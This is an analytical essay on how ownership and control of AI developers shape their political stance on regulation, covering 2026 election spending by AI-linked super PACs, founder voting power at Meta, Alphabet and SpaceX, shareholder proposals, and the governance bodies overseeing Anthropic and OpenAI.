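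Anthropic announced its gift in February, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described Public First as a group backing congressional candidates. But according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money, which went to a nonprofit associated with the super PACs, could not be spent on elections. The restriction has a limited effect, since a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up money for campaigns. Sledge also links to a July Reuters report about a $20 million donation, which may have been a second one.

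Companies can also set up ordinary political action committees, which collect voluntary contributions from staff and give directly to candidates. Anthropic created one in April 2026, and under federal law each employee can give it up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). These committees are much smaller. Google's gave campaigns $893,000, Amazon's $859,000, Microsoft's $587,000 and Anthropic's $62,000, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*.

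### What the two networks spent

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built up a large fund to punish candidates who supported rules it disliked and reward those who didn't. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

By 11 November 2026, Leading the Future's arms had spent $36.0 million for and against candidates and Public First's arms had spent $26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics, which took the figures from Federal Election Commission filings. The groups favouring lighter regulation also passed $47.0 million to other political committees, but a network can move funds between its own arms, so adding this to their total could count some money twice. Larger figures in the press measure different things.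 Quartz's $265 million is what the industry had committed through super PACs before the elections, and Stan's $79 million, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, covers spending by AI super PACs generally.

In these elections, the side favouring stronger rules spent about three dollars for every four spent by its opponents. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but that was not true here.

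The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $15.0 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little if it wanted a friendlier member of Congress. It may have wanted to deter other legislators from writing AI safety laws, but that threat is weaker when the other side spends nearly twice as much to protect legislators who do.

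Spending on candidates fell sharply after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. He attributes their caution to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network had just over $20 million left at the end.

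These results suggest that investors don't always rely on pressing executives to get their way. Andreessen and Horowitz, who are investors, spent their own money directly on politics. Sledge describes Leading the Future as a network financed by OpenAI's president and OpenAI's investors. These donations are good evidence that some investors want lighter rules. But investors who fund campaigns themselves don't need OpenAI's management to campaign for them, so their donations can't show how much they pressed management.

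Brockman's and Amodei's donations also show the limits of explaining politics by personal wealth. Both own stakes in companies worth close to $1 trillion, and a strict law that slowed the industry could cost either of them a fortune, yet they gave to opposite sides. Brockman gave far more, which fits the financial motive, but Amodei's donation doesn't fit it unless he thinks regulation will make his company more valuable.

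### Changes of tone in the autumn

Altman supported broad AI regulation when he first came to Washington, and Axios contrasted that in January 2026 with OpenAI's efforts to avoid it. In September, the heads of several AI companies publicly called for slower progress. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman had said such work did not need to wait for one (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

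The four companies in that lawsuit were owned differently. Two were privately held public benefit corporations, one had been publicly traded for years, and one had been publicly traded since June. Willingness to talk about slowing down was therefore not limited to private companies or to those with a public purpose in their charters.

Public statements also committed the companies to little, and the antitrust question gave every company a reason to wait before acting. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but someone could reject the tactic and still want Congress to override state laws. Leading the Future kept spending until the election.

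### Listed companies, private companies and public benefit corporations

The table lists each developer's position on pre-emption, as Tech Oversight and Amodei's op-ed describe it, and the main election money connected with it. It leaves out SpaceX, whose political interests also include rockets, satellites and a social network.

| Ownership | Company | Federal override of state AI laws | Main election money |
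| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed, founders hold the deciding votes | Meta | For | $65 million of company money for officials friendly to AI |
| Listed, founders hold the deciding votes | Alphabet | For | $0.9 million from its staff-funded committee |
| Listed, many shareholders | Amazon | For | $0.9 million from its staff-funded committee |
| Listed, many shareholders | Microsoft | For | $0.6 million from its staff-funded committee |
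| Private PBC, controlled by a nonprofit | OpenAI | For | Its president's personal money, for lighter regulation |
| PBC, private until November 2026 | Anthropic | Against a ten-year ban on state rules | $20 million of company money to a group favouring stronger rules |

All four listed companies want the override, as the argument about investors predicts. But OpenAI wants it too, although its shares aren't listed and a nonprofit controls its board. How much control shareholders have also makes no visible difference. Meta and Alphabet, which can ignore their outside shareholders, take the same position as Amazon and Microsoft, which can't, though Meta spends much more than the others trying to get the override.

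Anthropic's dissent is weak evidence that public benefit corporations (PBCs) resist regulation less. If ownership had no effect and exactly one of these six companies dissented, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the dissenter was one of the two PBCs. The companies' stakes in one another weaken the comparison further.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is more informative than comparing all six. They sell similar products, have the same legal form and were both worth close to $1 trillion in 2026, so a law on advanced models should cost them roughly the same. If legal form or private ownership determined a company's politics, the two would have behaved alike. Much of the difference must come from something else, such as their founders' beliefs, the bodies that choose their directors, or Anthropic's commercial interest in a reputation for safety, but the comparison can't separate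 these explanations.

Comparing a single company before and after a change in its legal form avoids some of these problems. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025. It spent $920,000 on lobbying in the quarter before, then $890,000, $1.0 million and $1.2 million in the next three quarters. Leading the Future was already running when OpenAI converted, and OpenAI's president remained one of its main backers. The conversion therefore did not visibly soften OpenAI's politics. It may be a weak test, though, because a nonprofit controlled the company both before and after.

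SpaceX's listing in June 2026 also provides little evidence. X spent $190,000 on lobbying in the quarter when SpaceX's shares began trading, compared with an average of $180,000 a quarter in 2025. But X is a social network, so its lobbying is almost no evidence of how xAI treats laws on its models. xAI's earlier decision to give up public benefit status is also hard to connect with any particular fight over regulation.

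Anthropic is the best case for observing how a listing affects a developer's behaviour toward regulators. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, describes its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The company remained politically active in the months before the filing. Its lobbying reached a record in the spring, and Amodei's donation became public in July.

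The prospectus does suggest limits to what Anthropic will do against its commercial interests. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does the same. He also says the business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. If that is right, Anthropic has sold shares on a plan that some future safety laws might restrict. It could support testing and disclosure rules, as it does now, and still fight a law that limited automated AI research, as investors would have good reason to expect.

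Amodei's decision on 30 November to delay training the next model went somewhat further than that reading of the prospectus suggests, since Anthropic did not wait for its competitors. But the delay was short, and the company could end it whenever it wanted. A law would take that choice away, so a company's willingness to pause voluntarily is only weak evidence that it would accept regulation.

All of this evidence comes from American politics, most of it from Washington. A company might be more cooperative in Brussels, where a strict law already exists, or less so in a state capital where fewer reporters are watching. Private lobbying can also differ from a company's public position. Six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, paid for 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, and 31 worked at firms that represented two or more of the six. Their lobbying reports don't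 have to reveal what the companies asked for. Anthropic's report for the last quarter of 2026, due in January, will be its first to cover any time as a listed company, though its shares weren't yet trading for most of that quarter.

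## Founder control and what outside shareholders can vote on

Founders usually keep control of a listed company through super-voting shares, which typically carry ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public carry one. A founder who owns a fraction s of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, has this part of the votes:

10s / (10s + 1 − s)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder with 13% of the shares has 1.30 / (1.30 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes. Outside shareholders own the other 87% of the company but have about 40% of the votes. If they vote 60 to 40 for a proposal that the founder opposes, it gets 60% of their 40%, or about 24% of the total, which looks like a heavy defeat. The proposal would fail even if every outsider supported it. The founder keeps a majority of the votes as long as the stake stays above one-eleventh of the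 company, about 9.1%.

Such a founder is also spending mostly other people's money. If a delay costs the company $10 billion, the founder bears $1.3 billion and the other shareholders bear the rest. A founder who worries about safety can therefore spend far more on it than an equally worried sole owner would, but one who thinks the danger is exaggerated can refuse precautions that the other shareholders would pay for.

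### Control of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

| Company | Who has control | Share of the company | Share of the votes | Votes left for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 13.5% | about 61% | about 39% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | about 6% | about 52% | about 48% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 42% | 82.3% | 17.7% |

Zuckerberg's position closely matches that of the founder in the example, as he holds nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares. The figures in the table follow Meta's proxy statements for recent annual meetings.

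Alphabet has three classes of stock, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Nearly half of its stock is in the class without votes, so Page and Brin can hold a majority of the votes with less than one-eleventh of the company. Their control is the weakest among the three companies. Neither has a majority alone, so outside shareholders would decide a vote on which they disagreed. They would also lose their joint majority if they sold or gave away a modest part of their holdings.

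Musk's control is much stronger. SpaceX's *S-1/A* says he would hold about 82.3% of the votes if the banks running the sale fully used their option to buy extra shares, and SpaceX later announced that they had. investingLive (2026) reported from the first public filing that he had 85.1% before the offering, so raising $75 billion from the public reduced his share of the votes by less than three percentage points. Before the offering, he also owned 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares. If he still does, holders of ordinary shares other than Musk have about 12% of the votes in total.

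Musk could also sell a great deal of stock without losing control of the board. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shareholders alone can elect a majority of the directors. Musk keeps that power as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, even if his share of the combined vote falls below half. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he cannot be fired without his own vote (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors.

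### What a founder can do with the votes

Technology companies usually defend super-voting shares by saying they let founders concentrate on a longer-term vision, as Fortune (2026) noted when SpaceX was considering them. Page and Brin made this argument to investors before Google's 2004 listing. The argument also applies to regulation. A chief executive who endorses a strict safety law, or delays a model for three months of tests, may see the share price drop by a tenth. At Microsoft, directors who answer to outside shareholders might then look for a new chief executive, whereas Zuckerberg can wait for the price to recover because nobody can dismiss him from Meta.

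In 2017, after the discovery that Russian operatives had used Facebook to influence American voters, Zuckerberg told investors that spending on security would reduce profits and that protecting the community mattered more than maximising them. In July 2018 the company forecast slower growth and higher costs. Its shares fell 19% in a day, erasing roughly $119 billion in market value, but Zuckerberg kept to the plan.

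The episode is decent evidence that control lets a founder survive a shock that might have got another executive fired. It is weaker evidence of willingness to accept regulation, because legislators in Washington and Europe were threatening the company with new laws at the time, and it spent on security partly to avoid them. Much of the fall also reflected slowing sales, which Zuckerberg had not chosen.

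### What the votes don't protect

Four years later Zuckerberg gave way. Meta was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality while its advertising business shrank, and its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value during 2022. That October Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cut at least 20% of its jobs and spend much less. Gerstner could not outvote Zuckerberg, but within three weeks Meta announced that it would dismiss 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. It announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, a year Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency".

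Zuckerberg may have reached the same conclusion without Gerstner, since revenue had fallen, and he kept spending heavily on virtual reality. Still, he cut costs soon after investors demanded it, even though nobody could remove him. A founder can ignore a shareholder vote much more easily than mass resignations by engineers whose shares have lost their value.

Musk is safe from dismissal, but he is more exposed to SpaceX's share price than almost anyone else. *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (The Next Web, 2026) puts his stake at about 42% of the company, which would be worth $735 billion at the target valuation of $1.75 trillion. If a delay lowered the share price by 14%, as in the earlier hypothetical example, Musk would lose about $103 billion on paper. A hired chief executive with $200 million in stock would lose $28 million. Musk may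 not care very much about the loss, though, because his stake would still be worth $632 billion.

Control also makes the founder's opinions matter more, and these vary between founders and from one law to another. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and testing for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. Musk, who ran and controlled xAI, said publicly that the state should probably pass the bill, while Meta and Google opposed it. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a different AI law, which requires developers to describe their training data.

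Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a cleaner comparison, because every developer had to decide on the same text within a few weeks. Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Microsoft and Amazon, where outside shareholders hold most of the votes, both signed.

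The three founder-controlled companies were less willing to sign, on average, than the other two, which counts against the idea that founder control makes companies readier to accept rules. They also disagreed among themselves, as one would expect if control mainly frees founders to follow their own judgment. But five companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and signing added little burden for most of them because the binding law applied to them anyway.

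### Studies of companies with super-voting shares

*Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) compared companies that have two classes of shares with otherwise similar companies that have one. The dual-class companies had fewer investors who trade in and out quickly and were less likely to become takeover targets. They also spent more on research relative to their size, and their sales grew faster. These findings support the claim that super-voting shares reduce short-term pressure. However, founders with ambitious plans are more likely to insist on such shares, and matching companies on their published accounts can't fully remove that difference.

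Companies that face less pressure from investors may use investors' money less well. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* that as the gap widened between insiders' votes and their financial stake, chief executives received higher pay, companies made more acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth, and investors placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the companies held. In *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then a member of the SEC, compared companies whose founders could keep their extra votes forever with companies whose extra votes expired. The two groups had similar valuations until about seven years after listing, when the first group began to trade at a marked discount. Alphabet and Meta passed that age long ago and became two of the world's most valuable companies, so the average is a poor guide to either.

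These studies measure effects on shareholders. For regulation, it matters more whether executives with secure jobs are less aggressive about raising profits in ways that harm the public. *Dual Class Ownership and Tax Avoidance* (McGuire, Wang and Wilson, 2014) comes closest to testing this. It found that companies avoided less tax as the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake widened. Avoiding tax, like fighting a safety law, raises profits but leaves people outside the company worse off. Insiders who can't lose their jobs apparently feel less need to avoid tax.

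This result offers only modest support for the hope that founder control softens resistance to rules. It probably arises because secure managers don't try as hard, and nothing in it suggests that they are more public-spirited. It is also hard to apply to AI, because chief executives rarely have strong feelings about the details of a tax return, whereas the founders of AI companies have spent years arguing in public about how fast the technology should advance.

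### How shareholders have voted on AI

A founder with enough votes can resist outside investors, whether those investors are impatient or cautious. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2020, shareholders of a listed American company can put a proposal on the agenda of the annual meeting if they have held at least $25,000 of its stock for one year or $2,000 for three. Most proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore even one that passes, though boards are reluctant to do so.

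Shareholder proposals on AI became common in 2024. Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm, asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread misinformation. Other investors asked Amazon for a board committee on AI, and the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to report on how it obtained training data for its models.

| Meeting | Request | Part of all votes cast | Estimated support among other shareholders |
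| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | about 17% | 43% to 50% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | about 18% | 37% to 42% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | about 10% | about 11% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on sources of training data | about 36% | about 36% |

The last column assumes that the founders voted against each proposal. The lower estimate for Meta is 17% divided by the 39% of votes that Zuckerberg doesn't hold. But founders always vote and many small shareholders don't. If a fifth of the outside votes went unused, outsiders cast only about 34% of the votes at the meeting, which raises the estimate to 50%. The higher figure for Alphabet uses the same turnout assumption, and the figure for Amazon excludes Jeff Bezos's stake of roughly 9%.

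So Zuckerberg's votes turned what would have been a close vote into a heavy defeat. Shareholders also rejected the proposals at Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder controlled the vote. An earlier proposal for a misinformation report at Microsoft, in December 2023, got only about 21% of the vote. Most of these investors evidently either did not want the modest precautions proposed or trusted management to handle the risks. None of the proposals called for a company to delay a model or support a law, and investors who won't vote for a report seem unlikely to vote for something that would cost money.

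Outside shareholders of Meta and Alphabet are far more united about the voting structure. Proposals to give every share one vote regularly win roughly a quarter of all votes at Meta and about 30% at Alphabet, including over 60% of outside shareholders' votes. The founders have defeated the proposals every year.

At companies where all shares carry equal votes, proposals for lobbying disclosure have won more support than proposals for AI reports. They usually ask a company to publish its payments to trade associations and to groups that lobby the public, which federal reports don't fully reveal. One at Amazon won about 47% of the vote in 2022. The same support among outside shareholders would have produced 18% of the vote at Meta, the largest spender on federal lobbying, and 8% at SpaceX.

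Low totals can also keep a proposal off later ballots. The SEC's 2020 rules let a company leave out a repeated proposal that recently won less than 5% of the votes on its first attempt, 15% on its second or 25% on its third. To reach 25%, a proposal needs about 52% of the outside votes at Alphabet and 64% at Meta. At SpaceX, the votes that Musk doesn't control come to only 17.7% of the total, so a proposal could win all of them and still fall short.

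### New limits on proposals

Companies can also now exclude proposals more easily. They may omit a proposal that concerns their ordinary business, unless it raises a significant policy issue. From 2021, the SEC's staff judged significance by whether the issue mattered to society. In February 2025 they returned to judging it by whether the issue mattered to the particular company. This change probably harms AI proposals less than most others, because an AI developer would have trouble arguing that the risks of AI are insignificant to its business. A company can still object that a proposal tries to manage it in too much detail, for instance by specifying which tests it should run.

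In November 2025 the SEC's staff went further and said they would stop ruling on most of these disputes for the meeting season that ran to September 2026. Previously, a company that wanted to omit a proposal normally asked the staff to confirm they would not object. Under the new policy, it could instead state that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. A shareholder who disagreed could sue, which costs far more than the $2,000 of stock that may qualify someone to make a proposal.

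Large funds have also faced limits on how they press companies. Investors with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if they don't try to influence control of it. The SEC's staff warned in February 2025 that a fund might lose this option by pressing management to adopt a policy and hinting that it would otherwise vote against directors. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the world's largest fund managers, briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say.

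Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, passed a law in 2025 that lets some listed companies require shareholders who submit proposals to hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. At SpaceX that would mean soliciting Musk, because everyone else together has less than 18% of the voting power. Another Texas law passed that year lets companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's target valuation of $1.75 trillion, 3% is worth $52.5 billion.

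### Investors who own a part of everything

Some investors have a financial reason to want AI companies to be careful, even if that reduces those companies' profits. These investors, called universal owners, hold so much of the market that harm one company does to others reduces their own returns. The usual examples are large pension funds and index funds, which buy shares in every company in a stock index. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), by the law professor Madison Condon, makes this argument about climate change. A fund that owns shares in an oil company along with insurers, farms and seaside hotels may gain if the oil company produces less.

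The example of the $200 billion AI developer shows how this could apply to a safety law. The law left the developer's shareholders $0.8 billion a year worse off and saved outsiders an expected $5 billion a year. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, loses $8 million a year through the developer and gains $10 million for each $1 billion of harm that the law prevents at other listed companies. The fund comes out ahead if more than $0.8 billion of the $5 billion, or 16%, would have fallen on those companies. A fund that owned 2% of the developer and 1% of every other company would need more than 32%, and an investor who owned only the developer's shares would never gain.

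A catastrophe that did $5 trillion of damage would seriously harm other companies, so 16% is a modest figure. Other objections are stronger than doubts about the size of the harm.

The first concerns the benefits of AI, which matter to universal owners because they also own the banks, retailers and drug companies that buy it. If the safety law delayed useful products and reduced those customers' profits by $1 billion a year, the fund would need 36% of the avoided harm to fall on listed companies. An investor that owns shares across the economy has reason to care about gains as well as losses, and a fund that expects large gains and doubts the danger will want AI companies to go faster.

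Fund managers also have little incentive to act on the argument. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), pointed out that a manager who improves a company's behaviour pays the full cost but earns only a tiny fee on the resulting gain, while rival funds that own the same shares benefit for free. Consistent with this, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the 2024 season, and BlackRock supported about 4%.

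Asset managers that pressed several AI developers to slow down together could be sued under antitrust law. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states brought such a case against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production.

Finally, a great deal of harm never affects share prices. If an AI system helped someone cause an epidemic, many of the victims would own no shares, and their suffering would lower the fund's returns only to the extent that it reduced companies' profits. A universal owner bears more of the harm a company does to others than an ordinary shareholder does, but it is a poor substitute for a government that considers everyone's interests.

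### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder and veteran of many shareholder campaigns, sued Meta's directors and Zuckerberg in Delaware to try to turn the universal-owner argument into a legal duty. He argued that most investors own diversified portfolios, so directors who serve their shareholders' interests must consider the company's effects on the rest of the economy. He alleged that Meta's leaders had pursued its own profits through products that harmed users and society, making its diversified shareholders poorer overall. McRitchie said Zuckerberg had a reason to do this because most of Zuckerberg's wealth was in Meta.

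Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the case in April 2024 for failing to state a valid claim. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company. Directors must try to increase its value over the long run, within the law, and need not consider how its conduct affects the other shares its investors own. Laster took the economic argument seriously and described it at length, but he concluded that accepting it would require a fundamental change to Delaware law.

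The ruling leaves the business judgment rule in place, so an AI developer's directors may still consider harm to others. But a universal owner who wants caution to protect the rest of its portfolio has no right to demand it in court. It can still vote, try to persuade management, or sell its shares, though an index fund can't sell while the company stays in the index.

### The pension funds' letters to SpaceX and Anthropic

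New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, tried persuasion twice in 2026, each time before the developer had sold shares to the public. In May he wrote to SpaceX with New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Together they represented more than $1 trillion in investments. According to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost Raise* (2026), they asked for either one vote per share or an expiry date for the extra votes. They also wanted a majority of independent directors, a chairman other than the chief executive, an independent committee to review deals between Musk's companies, and an end to a plan to send shareholders' claims to private arbitration instead of court.

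The letter's demands concerned accountability to shareholders and did not include AI safety. SpaceX's amended prospectus of 1 June still gave Musk's shares ten votes each and described SpaceX as a controlled company. Investors with $1 trillion could not obtain even an expiry date for the ten-vote shares, although SpaceX was seeking $75 billion from the public at the time. Many other buyers were evidently willing to accept the terms.

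Levine's second letter did cite growing concerns about safety and security. In it, he asked Dario Amodei on 15 October to postpone Anthropic's listing, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) reports that Levine pointed to the seriousness of Amodei's own concerns about models that might become uncontrollable. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the same caution should apply to the decision to go public.

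The city's funds had about $7 million invested in Anthropic at the time, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026). That is about 0.002% of the $330 billion that Levine oversees. But the funds also track indexes such as the Russell 3000, which covers most of the American stock market. Once Anthropic joined such an index, the funds would become long-term investors whether or not Levine approved of the company.

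This is the situation of a universal owner, although Levine did not rely much on that argument. He warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage Anthropic's share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). A shareholder who owned only Anthropic could have made the same point. Such an accident would probably cause far larger losses elsewhere in a $330 billion portfolio.

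Levine's request is direct evidence that shareholders don't always want growth as soon as possible. But he is an unusual shareholder. He is an elected official who answers to voters as well as to the 750,000 people whose pensions he oversees, and delaying the listing would have cost his funds almost nothing.

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that it would give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the same access as its employees so that METR could assess the company's risks. Amodei had proposed outside auditors the month before, so the decision can't be credited to Levine. Anthropic went ahead with its public share sale in November. The pension funds will have votes in Anthropic through their index holdings, but the founders' 50.1% is enough to outvote them on most matters put to a vote.

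## Bodies that can overrule investors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Super-voting shares let founders ignore outside shareholders, but they don't oblige founders to do anything for the public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, are supposed to protect each company's public mission. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's, so either could replace a board that fought a safety law to please investors. There is no public record of either doing so. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the company's staff forced it to reinstate him.

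### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". Three of its five classes of shares carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
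| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and fills the other three seats on the board. The founders win it whenever they agree, although they own about a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg estimates that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and his other figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, they could give away 98% of their stock and keep their majority, so giving away the 80% that each has pledged would not end their control.

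If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, and shareholders could no longer replace all of their directors at one meeting.

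Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), but neither can vote on ordinary matters. The shares that Microsoft and Nvidia bought alongside the offering don't carry that vote either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all want Congress to override state AI laws, but they can't use votes to make Anthropic agree. They could still use their contracts to put pressure on it. Google, for example, has promised Anthropic up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

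Going public reduced investors' formal power over Anthropic's board. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Now the founders' share determines who fills every seat that the trust doesn't. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve the change. They evidently did, although it was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

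### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who would elect a growing number of directors as time passed and the company raised more money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as a supplement to the public benefit corporation, because it gives people without a financial stake a say in choosing directors.

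In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, Anthropic announced. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic said the trust's appointees now made up a majority. But by early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors, and loops reports that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. According to Sharma, the trust also needs additional approval for one of its four choices, so it can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

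The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, which Nasdaq permits because Anthropic is a controlled company. Her seat doesn't let her veto a new trustee, but the notice gives Anthropic's leaders a chance to object before the trustees make an appointment.

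Anthropic (2026) says its trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. The four current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That may be less of a weakness in dealing with regulators, since Bernanke was a regulator and Fontaine advised a senator.

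Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a fifth trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees would be less independent if they came to see the role as a step toward a senior job at the company, but one departure doesn't show that they do.

The trust also has a direct say over some models. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, as Sharma explains. A company under pressure to keep up with a less careful rival would be likely to make this argument, so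 the requirement gives the trustees a say when competition is strongest.

### Dissolving the trust and enforcing its terms

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this mechanism a failsafe, and the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). The mechanism's full details were secret. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz complained in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had still not disclosed.

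The company's charter contained nothing that would help anyone remove the trustees. Shareholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trustees' consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. From this, loops inferred that any way around the trustees had to be in the trust agreement.

Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus on 26 October. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Class E shares, which give staff a vote only on limited matters, seem to exist at least partly to allow this.

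The founders' new share also changes who could use a kill switch. In June, the headline of a Fortune article, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), described a power that then belonged to investors. Since the listing, the founders have held 50.1% of the general vote, so outside shareholders can't form a simple majority without them, let alone a supermajority. The risk to the trustees has therefore shifted away from Wall Street and towards the people who run the company.

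If the trustees ignored the trust agreement, someone would have to sue to enforce it. Anthropic, the voting trustees and the holder of the founders' share each have the right to do so. Outside shareholders have that right only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. Sharma explains that the 10% calculation excludes the founders' share and any shares the trustees own.

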